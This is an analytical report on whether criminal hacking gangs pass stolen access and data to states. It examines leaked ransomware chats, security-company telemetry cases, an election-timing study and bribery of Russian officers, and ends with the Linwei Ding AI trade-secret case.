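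PYMNTS's *Hacking Ringleader ‘Stern’ Identified by Law Enforcement* pointed out that earlier American and British measures had connected Kovalev to "Ben" and "Bentley" but not to Stern. Nisos used an email address and a video to trace the Bentley of the 2020 and 2021 chats to a different man, Maksim Galochkin, but allowed that both men might have used the name at different times. It is hard to work out who was repeating whom in the chats because a nickname identifies only an account, which more than one person may have used.

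Kovalev's past offers mixed evidence on whether the FSB protected him. An analyst at Intel 471 told KrebsOnSecurity that Bentley had worked closely on GameOver Zeus and had apparently shared a forum account with its author, Evgeniy Bogachev. If so, Kovalev knew a man whose botnet had already been used to look for foreign secrets. In about 2015 Kovalev reportedly began making "Botnet", a film about cybercrime, and Russian police raided the production company as part of an investigation into hackers. According to Forbes.ru, investigators from Sergei Mikhailov's FSB unit took part. So at least one part of the FSB seems to have been investigating Kovalev's circle a few years before his staff came to believe that the service protected him.

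Mikhailov was arrested for treason at the end of 2016. Kovalev may have found new contacts after that, or his employees may have mostly imagined them. The German accusation that he led the gang doesn't establish whether the FSB helped him, since he could have led it either way. But it gives investigators a person whose travel, phones and money they can try to trace.

### Black Basta

In February 2025 someone leaked about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a ransomware gang with roots in Conti. The messages covered the year to September 2024. The leaker accused the gang of attacking Russian banks, which would have broken the usual rule against robbing Russians.

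Armenian police arrested the gang's leader in June 2024, and he was free again within days. In the chats, he told a colleague that he had contacted high-ranking officials, who had arranged a "green corridor" for him. His account is slightly stronger evidence than Angelo's gossip because he was describing his own escape, but he also had an obvious motive to impress his staff.

If the story is true, it is a case of protection, but it doesn't establish that the officials received any stolen data.

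### The Silent Ransom Group

In early October 2026, an unidentified source posted an archive of another Russian gang's chats without explaining why. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, examined thousands of messages from August 2025 to September 2026. In them, gang members openly discussed what to do with a victim whose data was worth more to a government than to the victim.

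The Silent Ransom Group steals files and threatens to publish them, without encrypting anything. It specialises in American law firms and sends people into their offices to copy files onto a flash drive. It recruited many of these "agents" through job advertisements on Telegram. The leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was useful.

Other sources support parts of the archive. Chainalysis connected cryptocurrency addresses in it to known extortions by the group, and the FBI had already warned about impostors visiting offices. The members also wrote about kidnapping executives and making masks of real lawyers, but nothing in the messages shows that they did either.

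In April 2026 the leader suggested targeting a man he described as a senior employee of a major military contractor who worked with the US Army. He recognised that they would need a different way to make money from such a company than from an ordinary victim. Another member replied that the money could come from the Russian Ministry of Defence, added a laughing face and said he was going to bed.

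Martin found no sign that the ministry had contacted the group, ordered anything from it or paid it. Nobody in the conversation seems to have had a buyer ready, since anyone with a regular contact in military intelligence would probably have mentioned him, or at least asked the leader to take the discussion elsewhere. But the idea of selling to the state came up easily, within one short conversation, once an ordinary ransom looked impractical.

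The following month, members opened a separate channel about recruiting American sailors in gay bars near naval bases to learn about the movements of submarines that carry nuclear weapons. This looks less like a joke, because they began to collect details of the bases and nearby bars. The information also had no obvious use in extorting law firms. Somebody may have asked for it, or the members may have convinced themselves that somebody would. The messages do not show that they recruited any sailors or learned anything secret. One member proposed working with a veteran who had ties to the Wagner mercenary group, but this does not show that anyone ordered the plan.

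Money may be part of the reason the plan for the contractor's employee went no further in the chats. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the gang allegedly took the $207 million from 27 law firms over six months. That is about $7.7 million per firm, roughly a hundred times the highest price i-Soon allegedly charged a Chinese ministry for a mailbox. The gang's figures may be inflated, but even at a tenth of that amount, a law firm that pays would be a much better source of money than a ministry that might respond to an offer by threatening arrest.

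## Incident data: access passing between criminal and state groups

Security companies can sometimes see what happens on a victim's computer, because their software records which programs ran, when they ran and which outside servers they contacted. If a criminal's program downloads a spying tool that only one state group is known to use, the criminals' access has probably passed to that group. The records rarely show whether the access was sold, handed over on orders or stolen, because all three can leave the same traces.

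Telemetry is also much better at revealing transfers of access than transfers of files, because a buyer of access has to enter the victim's network and may leave traces there. If a crew copies a company's files and sells them a month later, the sale leaves no trace on the company's network.

### How investigators spot a change of hands

One well-documented example involves two criminal groups, with no state involved. In 2023 Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, investigated a break-in where intruders spent six days stealing passwords and installing a custom-made backdoor, a hidden program that would let them return. After almost three weeks without activity, somebody logged in with the stolen passwords and launched the Cactus gang's ransomware within days.

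Talos considered whether the attack was the work of one gang, two unrelated gangs, or two connected gangs. The waves shared no tools or servers, and nobody used the backdoor. The early intruders had also deleted an account they had created, as if they were finished. This suggested two groups, and the reuse of the stolen passwords connected them. Talos concluded with high confidence that an access broker it calls ToyMaker had given Cactus the access.

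Talos at first suspected a state group because the intruders used their own tools and no common criminal malware. An unusual custom tool is therefore weak evidence that a government is involved.

Investigators also look for a change in targets to infer a handoff to a state. Suppose a gang infects 10,000 computers to mine cryptocurrency, and a second program then appears on only 12 of them, all belonging to army officers. That would suggest a handoff, because a thief would have no obvious reason to pick those 12.

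Two intruders can also end up on the same computer by chance. If a botnet has infected 2 percent of a country's computers and a spy agency independently breaks into 500 computers there, about ten will carry both infections. Coincidence is less likely if the two infections happened close together, but the evidence of a handoff is much stronger if the criminal program downloaded the spying tool. Talos treats a pause or a change of tools as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

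### Talos's three classes

In May 2025 Cisco Talos proposed the clearest available definitions of groups that specialise in breaking into networks and passing on the access, dividing these groups into three classes.

| Talos's class | Why the group breaks in | Who receives the access | Talos's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financially motivated | Profit | Mostly other criminals, occasionally a state | ToyMaker |
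| State-sponsored | To help a government's operations | Usually other groups working for the same state | ShroudedSnooper, from Iran |
| Opportunistic | Profit, sometimes alongside state work | Both criminals and states | UNC5174, from China |

A handoff occurs when a financially motivated group sells access to a state, and Talos notes that the seller may not know who the buyer is. ShroudedSnooper passing access to another Iranian state group is not a handoff, because no independent criminal is involved.

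Talos also lists signs that help tell the classes apart. Groups that work for profit tend to take passwords, ignore the victim's documents and sell the access quickly. State-sponsored groups may copy email before passing on the access, and can hold it for longer. In one Israeli case, more than a year passed between the break-in and the transfer.

The classes depend on motive, which telemetry does not record. An analyst can recognise a group as opportunistic only after seeing it deal with both criminal and state customers. A broker who has sold to 50 ransomware crews and secretly to one intelligence service would remain in the financially motivated class until somebody discovered the broker's dealings with that service.

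### From criminals to states

The most direct claim of a handoff concerns UNC5174. Talos writes that the person behind it is suspected of being a former member of Teng Snake, a Chinese hacktivist group. Teng Snake reportedly offered personal data and access to South Korea's health department on a criminal forum in 2022. In 2023, UNC5174 broke into organisations in North America, Britain, Australia and Southeast Asia. According to Talos, it then made money by transferring the access to state-sponsored groups, which used it for long-term espionage.

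If this is right, UNC5174 is a clear case of a hacker supplying a state. But Talos gives no confidence level for the claim, does not identify the buyers and describes no individual transfer. According to the published summary of a talk at a conference run by AVAR, an association of anti-virus researchers, opportunistic attackers have resold high-value targets to governments while selling other victims on the black market. The summary gives no example.

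#### SocGholish and RomCom

In September 2025, somebody at an American civil engineering firm clicked on a fake browser update and installed SocGholish, malware whose criminal operators sell access to infected computers. Their customers have included Evil Corp and the LockBit ransomware group. Within half an hour, SocGholish had delivered malware from RomCom, a Russia-aligned group, according to Arctic Wolf's *Russian RomCom Utilizing SocGholish to Deliver Mythic Agent to U.S. Companies*. Arctic Wolf, a security company whose software blocked the RomCom malware, had never before seen SocGholish deliver anything from the group.

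The RomCom program was built to run only on one organisation's network, so somebody had singled out that organisation before the infection or very soon after it. This makes a chance overlap unlikely and suggests that the SocGholish operators were deliberately supplying RomCom.

It is less clear that they were supplying a state. Arctic Wolf attributes the operation to Unit 29155 of the GRU, mainly because SocGholish had earlier delivered Raspberry Robin, malware that American agencies associate with that unit. But SocGholish has many customers, so an earlier delivery is weak evidence of who was behind this one. Arctic Wolf also rates its confidence as medium to high in its summary, the rating The Hacker News (2025) reported, but as high in its conclusion. The evidence of a political motive is also weak, since the targeted firm's known connection to Ukraine was some past work for a city with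 close ties to the country.

*10 Things I Hate About Attribution*, published by the security company Proofpoint in mid-2025, instead describes RomCom as a criminal group that also spies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the group began targeted espionage there while continuing its usual crimes with the same custom tools. It seems to reserve its best attacks, which exploit software flaws unknown to the manufacturers, for spying. Proofpoint could not establish whether the Russian government gives the group orders or has co-opted its capabilities in some other way.

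It is unclear from the tools whether RomCom broke into the engineering firm to spy or to make money. Proofpoint's analysts initially thought the group used one backdoor for spying and another for crime, but they later saw both in break-ins for money. RomCom may have wanted the firm's files for Russian intelligence, or it may have planned to extort the firm, in which case one criminal group was buying access from another.

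#### The broker with the open server

In the summer of 2026, the security company CloudSEK reported on a server that a Russian-speaking hacker had left open to the internet. It held a dated record of his commands. He broke into organisations in more than a dozen countries but did not encrypt their data or extort them. Weeks later, different ransomware gangs claimed some of the same victims. CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that he was an access broker.

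One of the victims was Martec Marine, an Italian company that makes safety systems for ships, including naval vessels. The hacker gained lasting control of its network in January 2026, and an extortion gang called Tengu claimed it as a victim the next month. The gang is the only publicly known customer, though a foreign navy might have been interested in the company's files.

He treated Ukraine differently from his other targets. Late in the recorded period he stole source code from Ukrainian defence and aerospace organisations. He also collected hundreds of screenshots from exposed computers and hundreds of images from internet-connected cameras at Ukrainian sites. In July 2026 the Dutch intelligence services had warned that Russian state hackers were using such cameras to help find Ukrainian troops and equipment. CloudSEK judges with moderate-to-high confidence that the collection was linked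 to a state.

The camera images are the best evidence for this judgment, because a ransomware gang would have little use for them. But the hacker got into the cameras with a freely available tool, and a patriotic criminal could have read about the method and tried it himself. CloudSEK found no evidence of an order, a buyer or a delivery.

CloudSEK's report is also inconsistent about the hacker's relationship to the state. The summary calls him a contractor who sold access and camera images to state buyers, while the final assessment says he might have been following orders, doing contracted work or selling what he had already collected. The more cautious version fits the evidence better. The summary also dates the end of the record to "late 2026", which must be a mistake, because news of the report appeared on August 4. The Ukrainian news article *Российские хакеры продают доступ к сетям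 и шпионят за Украиной* (24 Канал, 2026) says the hacker earns millions and spies for the Russian services, but CloudSEK's report gives no figure for his earnings.

#### Criminal tools on military computers

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2024 suggested that Russia had outsourced some of its spying to criminals, especially in Ukraine. It cited a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2049, which in June 2024 used XWorm and Remcos, two programs popular with criminals, to infect at least 50 Ukrainian military devices. Microsoft saw no obvious criminal purpose and inferred that the group was serving the Russian government.

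The inference about the government is reasonable, but the evidence that criminals did the work is weak, because almost anyone, including an intelligence officer, can get XWorm or Remcos. Without a sign that a known criminal gang controlled the infections, the evidence shows only an overlap of tools.

### Turla's takeovers

American officials say that Turla, the hacking group that took over old Andromeda infections in Ukraine, is part of the FSB's Center 16. Officers of a different FSB unit, Center 18, allegedly used Alexsey Belan to hack Yahoo.

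In December 2021, somebody plugged an infected USB stick into a Ukrainian computer, CyberScoop reported. The stick carried a 2013 version of the Andromeda malware. Turla re-registered at least three of the botnet's expired addresses, according to Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections*. MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, dates the campaign to August and September 2022.

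CyberScoop treats the USB infection as the start of Turla's attack, but it may have been an old criminal infection that was still spreading on its own. Either way, Turla did not need the criminals' help. Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that found the takeover, suspected Turla because the tools and methods resembled those in Turla's earlier operations. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant warned that other attackers could also register expired addresses.

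The Amadey case is harder to classify. Criminals use Amadey, a botnet program, mostly to install cryptocurrency miners on victims' computers. In March and April 2024, Microsoft saw Turla use Amadey infections to put its own backdoors on selected devices associated with the Ukrainian military. Turla first ran a survey program on promising machines, such as those connecting through Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian front-line troops use.

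Microsoft could not determine whether Turla paid to use the Amadey botnet, which would be a sale of access to a state, or secretly broke into its control panels, which would be a takeover. Turla's installer included the address of a separate Turla server. Microsoft thinks this could mean that Turla did not directly control Amadey's own servers, which would be consistent with either renting part of the botnet or breaking in and gaining only limited access.

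The timing doesn't settle the question either. Microsoft's antivirus software was switched off on several of the devices when they were infected, so the company saw Turla's tools there only weeks or months later.

Microsoft also thinks that Turla reached a Ukrainian military device in January 2024 through a backdoor belonging to Storm-1837, a Russia-based group that targets Ukrainian drone pilots. It inferred this because the backdoor and Turla's program ran close together in time and because Turla's installer closely resembled the one in the Amadey operation. It did not see the backdoor download the program. Storm-1837 seems to be a spying group, so this is probably not a case of a state using criminals.

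### From states to criminals

State groups also pass access to criminals. These cases don't count as handoffs in this report, but they can show how state hackers come to work with criminals.

The Iranian group Pioneer Kitten is the best example. In August 2024 the FBI and two other American agencies reported that it had sold access to victims' networks on criminal markets and had worked directly with members of the ransomware operations NoEscape, RansomHouse and ALPHV for a share of the ransoms. It didn't tell these partners that it was based in Iran. The FBI believes that the group separately steals data for the Iranian government, including from organisations in Israel and Azerbaijan.

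However, the FBI thought the Iranian government had probably not approved the ransomware work, because the hackers worried about officials monitoring their cryptocurrency, so they seem to have been doing it on the side. RansomHouse was also one of the gangs that claimed victims of the Russian-speaking broker CloudSEK described. An extortion crew can evidently get access from very different suppliers without looking into them closely.

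North Korean state hackers have worked with at least one ransomware gang and used the software of another. In October 2024 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that began that May, when a North Korean group it calls Jumpy Pisces got into a network through a stolen account. In early September somebody entered the network through the same account, and an attack with the Play gang's ransomware followed. The North Korean group's control software had stopped communicating shortly before.

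This closely resembles the ToyMaker case, in which a stolen login also connected two stages of an attack. Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the two groups were collaborating, but could not tell whether the North Koreans had sold the access or joined the ransomware attack as partners.

In the Qilin case, by contrast, a state group used a criminal supplier's product. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that Moonstone Sleet, another North Korean group, had used Qilin's ransomware against a small number of organisations since late February. The group had previously used only its own ransomware. Microsoft did not report that either side had given the other access to a victim.

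Whether a 2023 Russian case involved criminals depends on how the recipients are classified. Microsoft saw Aqua Blizzard, an FSB group, apparently pass access to 34 Ukrainian devices to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0593. Microsoft described the recipients as cybercriminals, but the security company ESET had known the same group since 2018 as InvisiMole and considered it a spying operation. If ESET is right, the apparent handoff was between two spying groups.

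Money is enough to explain the Iranian and North Korean cases. Neither shows a criminal giving a state anything except perhaps a share of a ransom. A gang that already deals with state hackers could more easily offer them stolen files, but no one has published evidence that Play, Qilin or Pioneer Kitten's partners did.

### Other explanations for the same traces

RomCom and another group may have the same supplier. In February 2025, during a lull in RomCom's activity, Proofpoint saw a set of emails nearly identical to RomCom's. They were sent through the same network of hijacked routers and led to similar fake file-sharing pages, but they delivered a different program, which other researchers had seen lead to Morpheus ransomware.

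Proofpoint considered four explanations:

- both groups bought their infrastructure from a third party
- RomCom had temporarily provided its own infrastructure to the other group
- the other group was RomCom's usual supplier and was now working for itself
- the two were the same group, testing a new program

Proofpoint thought some link was very likely but could not choose between the explanations, even though its researchers had the emails, web pages and malware to compare. Claims that rest only on a shared server or a similar email therefore deserve considerable caution.

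False flags are another possibility. Talos points out that a spying group might pass its access to a ransomware gang to hide its earlier activity behind the damage. An investigator might then blame the gang for the whole break-in, which could hide state involvement altogether. If the gang instead appeared to have arrived before the spies, handoffs from criminals would look more common than they are. No published evidence suggests that either happened in the cases here.

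When the same tools appear in criminal and state intrusions, the hardest explanation to rule out is that one person did both. In April 2026 Cisco Talos wrote that some state-sponsored hackers had likely also worked for personal profit, as members of APT41 did. If someone breaks into a bank for himself and a ministry for an intelligence officer, his tools will appear in both places even though nobody gave or sold him anything. The hacker CloudSEK described could be such a case, because he used the same servers and much of the same software for both kinds of work. He may still have delivered the Ukrainian material to an officer, but the shared tools are evidence only of who collected it.

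### How many cases are handoffs?

Seven of these cases could involve a criminal helping a state. A handoff counts as deliberate here if the criminal chose to pass on the access or data, even without knowing who would receive it.

| Case | Date of activity | Company's stated confidence | What the public evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC5174 supplies Chinese state groups | 2023 | None given | A reported deliberate handoff, without published details |
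| SocGholish delivers RomCom's program | September 2025 | Medium to high, or high, that the GRU was behind it | A probable deliberate transfer to a group whose ties to the state are disputed |
| Turla uses Amadey | March to April 2024 | None given on how it got access | Either a purchase or a takeover |
| Turla uses Andromeda | 2022 | "Suspected" Turla | A takeover |
| CloudSEK's broker spies on Ukraine | 2025 to 2026 | Moderate to high that a state was involved | An overlap |
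| RomCom spies and steals | Since 2022 | Unclear whether the state gives orders | An overlap |
| Storm-2049 infects military devices | June 2024 | Inferred from the targets | An overlap |

Only the UNC5174 case is reported as a deliberate handoff to a state, and outsiders can't check the details. The SocGholish case may be another, if RomCom was acting for Russian intelligence at the engineering firm, and the Amadey case may be a third, if Turla paid for the access. Three other cases show only that crime and espionage involved the same people, tools or targets. No company has published both the criminal's side and the state's side of a deal in any of the seven cases.

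## How common handoffs are: statistics and the bribery explanation

Nobody knows what share of criminal hackers pass stolen data or access to a state. Security companies have published a few possible cases, but there is no complete list of break-ins to compare them with. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), a study of low-level hackers in the war in Ukraine, notes that academics find it extremely hard to collect data even on states' own attacks.

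How common handoffs are also depends on whether one counts gangs or victims. Conti attacked more than 1,000 organisations in under two years. If it had given an intelligence service the files of five of them, it would count as a gang that makes handoffs, but at least 99.5 percent of its victims would not have had their files handed over.

### Attacks before elections

Researchers can at least test whether gangs behave as a state would want them to. For *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*, Nershi and Grossman (2022) combined victims they had collected from the gangs' leak sites with a security company's list, for a total of 4,194 victims from May 2019 to May 2022. Eight Russia-based groups had claimed 1,910 of these. The other 47 groups were based elsewhere or had no known origin, so some may also have been Russian.

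Nershi and Grossman predicted that Russia-based gangs would attack more often before elections in Western democracies. Gangs might do this for money, because victims may pay more readily when an election is close. If so, gangs outside Russia should do the same, so they compared the two groups.

They counted daily attacks in the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Five of the six held a national election between February 2020 and April 2022. The calculation allowed for differences between countries and between months.

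| Period before the election | Extra daily attacks per country, Russia-based gangs | Extra daily attacks per country, other gangs |
|---|---:|---:|
| One month | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Two months | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Only the increases for Russia-based gangs were statistically significant. The paper describes them as a 27 to 42 percent rise in the chance of an attack, but the model estimates extra attacks per day. An extra 0.42 attacks a day comes to about 38 more victims per country over three months. In a second version of the model, which recorded only whether there was any attack that day, the chance of an attack rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nershi told SC Media that the pattern suggests "there may be political motivations" behind the Russian groups.

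Other gangs' attacks also rose, and in the last month by almost as much, which weakens the contrast with them. If the two sets of estimates are independent, the published margins of error imply that none of the three gaps in the table is statistically significant. In the second version, the gaps for two and three months are significant. But these margins are unreliable when a study covers only six countries.

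Two of the elections also fit the theory poorly. Members of parliament and regional delegates choose Italy's president, so there was no public vote to disrupt. Canada's prime minister called the 2021 election only five weeks beforehand, so gangs could hardly have planned attacks around it two months before the vote.

The American figures alone could have produced much of the result. More than half of the victims were in the United States, and the model removes only monthly changes that all six countries share. Conti emerged in July 2020, four months before the presidential election. A large new Russian gang with mostly American victims would have raised the American count that autumn regardless of when the election was held.

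A larger study shows how easily this could happen. Müller and Yannikos (2026), in *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data*, collected 27,629 posts from 325 groups and found that 15 groups accounted for over half of them. They warn that posts show when a gang named a victim, which may be long after the break-in. A post that appears a month before an election could therefore follow a theft in the spring.

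Nershi and Grossman also broke the increase down by type of victim. Attacks on government bodies rose slightly. Attacks on media, finance, energy and utility companies, which might have caused public chaos, fell in the three months before elections. Most of the increase was in attacks on other organisations. Nershi and Grossman tentatively favour a "spillover" explanation, in which hackers whom the Russian government hires for election operations reuse their methods to make money on the side. That would link the attacks to the state, but the methods would be passing from state work to crime. An ordinary rise in crime could also explain the pattern, since it too would mostly affect other organisations.

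The study therefore offers moderate evidence of timing that suits Moscow, but it does not test whether anyone gave stolen files to the state. It says that Conti's leaders gave documents from Bellingcat to the FSB. That claim relies on secondhand accounts of the leaked chats, and the published messages do not show a delivery.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Paper* summarises a later version with two more findings. Companies that left Russia or suspended business there after the 2022 invasion were more likely to suffer ransomware attacks in the following months. This suggests revenge, though patriotic criminals could have taken revenge without orders. Total daily attacks fell after the invasion, perhaps because Russia had enlisted some of the hackers against Ukraine, but there are other possible causes, including the break-up of Conti.

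### Later counts

More recent data have not made handoffs much easier to count. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project that records politically relevant hacking, tracked 41 ransomware attacks in EU countries in 2025. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) reports that 23 of these were publicly attributed to a criminal group, but that such attributions mostly omit the country of origin. Anybody repeating the election test with these attacks would therefore struggle to tell which gangs were Russian.

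The labels can also change years later. In 2022 and 2023, analysts regarded NoName057(16), a group that floods European websites with traffic, as patriotic volunteers, so a count made in 2023 would have listed its attacks as independent. In December 2025, the United States and its partners wrote that a body established on behalf of the Kremlin had created the group, and that the body's employees helped select targets.

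EuRepoC's data do support the idea that Russia tolerates hackers who rob foreigners. *Hand and Glove* (2025), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, reports that only 3.6 percent of incidents traced to Russia hit targets inside the country. For incidents traced to the United States, the domestic share was more than eight times as high. Some of the difference may exist because Russian victims appear less often in the public sources EuRepoC uses.

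Estimates of the state's share of ransomware vary widely. The security company Sophos wrote in 2026 that state-backed attacks make up a very small part of the total. Most criminals take whatever access they can get and choose among their victims afterwards, and some inexperienced affiliates do not fully know who their victim is until they have stolen the data. If so, an ordinary gang's handoff would usually start with something it found by chance. But Sophos was describing attacks that states carry out or sponsor, and a criminal theft followed by a secret sale to a spy would still look like an ordinary criminal theft.

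Romania's cyber security agency takes almost the opposite view. Its head, Dan Cîmpean, said in February 2026 that recent ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure were likely part of a Russian campaign to destabilise the country, according to The Record's *Ransomware gangs advancing Moscow’s geopolitical aims, Romanian cyber chief warns*. The agency attributes about 80 percent of cyber incidents in Romania to criminal groups supported by Russian intelligence, Odessa Journal reports.

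The 80 percent figure is a poor guide to how often gangs hand over data. "Supported" could mean anything from direct orders to a promise not to prosecute. Cîmpean points out that the attacks coincided with political decisions about Ukraine, but this is the same kind of evidence the election study used, without a comparison group.

### Officers who want only money

Hackers and security officers may also be close because the hackers bribe the officers. The clearest example is Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer who ran a counterintelligence department in the Russian city of Perm. In April 2024 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison for taking $1.7 million from hackers and promising to shield them from prosecution, according to The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers*.

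Krebs on Security (2024) reported that the hackers sold stolen payment card details through online shops, including one called Trump's Dumps. Justin Sherman analysed the case for the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In 2016 Tsaregorodtsev discovered what the hackers were doing and asked them for a bribe. In February 2022 the Interior Ministry's police, who are separate from the FSB, arrested six of the hackers, and they informed on him. He had 100 gold bars. His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud, not bribery, because he had not provided the protection he sold.

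Sherman saw no sign of a higher political purpose, such as spying on valuable foreign targets. Tsaregorodtsev was one officer in a provincial city, taking bribes. He also had little financial reason to ask for stolen files. Even at the highest price i-Soon allegedly charged Chinese ministries, $75,000 per mailbox, he would have needed to sell about 23 mailboxes to match what he made from bribes.

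Other officials have made similar arrangements. Marat Tambiev, a major in Moscow's Investigative Committee, was working on a case against the Infraud Organization, an international cybercrime group. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, he offered not to hand over about $147 million in cryptocurrency to the authorities, and received a 16-year sentence. Roman Seleznev, who stole card data on a large scale, admitted that the FSB's cybercrime division protected him. SWP writes that a tip from his FSB contacts helped him avoid a 2009 arrest that American agents had travelled to Moscow to witness. Police caught him in the Maldives five years later.

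Criminals can get this kind of protection without an intelligence service. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Dmitry Golubov, a Ukrainian accused of card fraud, left jail after two influential politicians persuaded a judge to drop his case.

A gang can even be wrong about whom it is dealing with. Russian authorities have accused a Moscow man, Ruslan Satuchin, of posing as an FSB officer in September 2022 to extort money from a member of Conti (Cluley, 2026, *Notorious ransomware gang allegedly blackmailed by fake FSB officer*). If their conversation had leaked and no criminal case had followed, it might have looked like good evidence that the FSB was in contact with the gang.

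Bribery explains better than espionage why an officer might protect hackers whose stolen data have no intelligence value, and why another agency might arrest them anyway. But it cannot explain why FSB officers asked for particular people's mailboxes in the Yahoo case. An officer who takes a hacker's money could also collect intelligence from him, because the officer knows what the hacker steals and has the power to demand it.

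The Perm case fits Recorded Future's view that Russia protects the criminals it finds useful, because a gang selling American card numbers had little to offer the state. But it fits equally well with the explanation that a local officer lacked the influence to stop the police.

### Which cases become public

Russian courts are more likely to expose bribery than espionage. When an officer takes a bribe, prosecutors can present it as one man's crime, but if he receives stolen diplomatic files for the FSB, they are a state secret. Sherman recounts the case of Lurk, a hacking group whose 21 members went to prison in 2022. One of them had published material supposedly showing that the FSB had recruited the group to hack the US Democratic Party. The authorities did not mention the allegation or say they were investigating it. His claim may have been false, but a true one would probably have received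 the same treatment. (Even the treason trials of the Center 18 officers were secret.)

American indictments have the opposite bias. A foreign spy's involvement makes a hacking case more important to American prosecutors and newspapers, who have little interest in a Russian gang that bribes a local policeman. Russian court cases therefore show more corruption and American ones more espionage, and both leave out the handoffs that stayed secret.

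Researchers also study some countries more closely than others. SWP notes that Western analysts have concentrated on China, Iran, Russia and North Korea for over a decade. In EuRepoC's data, these four states account for more than 70 percent of the state-backed threats to Europe and its partners. They are very active, but analysts are also more likely to find cases where they are looking. Rottinger and colleagues think China's activity in particular is probably undercounted, partly because reports often describe broad campaigns without naming the victims.

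The true rate of handoffs is hard to estimate from public cases. Müller and Yannikos found 325 ransomware groups, but there is detailed public evidence or an official accusation of requests from an intelligence service for only a couple of them, mainly Conti and Evil Corp. Two out of 325 is less than 1 percent, but the true share could be higher. Somebody leaked Conti's chats and Western agencies spent years investigating Evil Corp, while nobody has examined the other gangs nearly as closely.

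### How much a known contact should count

Suppose a leak reveals that a gang's leader regularly talks to an FSB officer. This should raise the estimated probability that the gang passes on stolen data, but how much depends on how many other gangs have such contacts for different reasons. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Imagine 1,000 gangs, of which 50, or 5 percent, pass data to a state. Outsiders know of a contact with an officer in 60 percent of those gangs, which makes 30. Of the 950 gangs that pass on nothing, 20 percent also have a known contact, because they pay bribes, inform on rivals or have a relative in the service. That makes 190. So 220 gangs have a known contact, and 30 of them pass on data:

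*30 ÷ (30 + 190) = 14 percent*

Discovering that a gang has a contact nearly triples the estimated chance that it passes anything on, from 5 to 14 percent. About six in seven gangs with a known contact still pass on nothing. These estimates change considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Gangs with a known contact that pass on data | Gangs with a known contact that do not | Chance that a gang with a known contact passes on data |
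|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Innocent or corrupt contacts are half as common (10%) | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Innocent or corrupt contacts are twice as common (40%) | 30 | 380 | 7% |
| Gangs that pass on data hide their contacts better (30% known) | 15 | 190 | 7% |

The result also depends on the starting figure. If 20 percent of gangs passed on data, the estimate for a gang with a known contact would rise to 43 percent. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between 5 and 20 percent.

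In the original example, a gang without a known contact still has a 2.6 percent chance of passing on data, so finding no contact is only mildly reassuring. A burst of attacks before an election should also barely change the estimate, since a gang could time its attacks that way without passing on any data.

A dated message in which the officer asks for a particular diplomat's mailbox would be much stronger evidence. If such a message were 20 times as likely to turn up in a gang that passes on data as in one that only pays bribes, it would raise the estimate from 14 to 76 percent.

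## Recorded thefts from AI developers and who benefited

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge threw out half of the convictions because prosecutors had proved the theft but not that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. There is a similar gap in the much larger dispute over Chinese companies that copy the abilities of American AI models, where companies fairly clearly gained but there is little evidence that a state was involved.

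### Linwei Ding's files

Ding joined Google in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal account on Google's cloud service, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

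The documents described the machines that train and run Google's large AI models. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The trade secrets that prosecutors described did not include model weights, so anyone with Ding's files would still have to build the supercomputer and then train a model on it.

His plans were commercial. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names the company as Rongshu. By early 2023 he was setting up his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

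Prosecutors had less evidence connecting Ding to the state. In presentations to investors, he cited Chinese policies that favour AI. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, which encourages skilled people to come and work in China, and wrote that he would help the country reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also argued that he intended to help two state-controlled organisations build a supercomputer and design chips.

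The jury took three hours to convict the former Google worker on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who had also sentenced Karim Baratov in the Yahoo case, overturned that conviction less than seven months later. He ruled that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding planned to give it the secrets. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic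 espionage by US judge* (2026).

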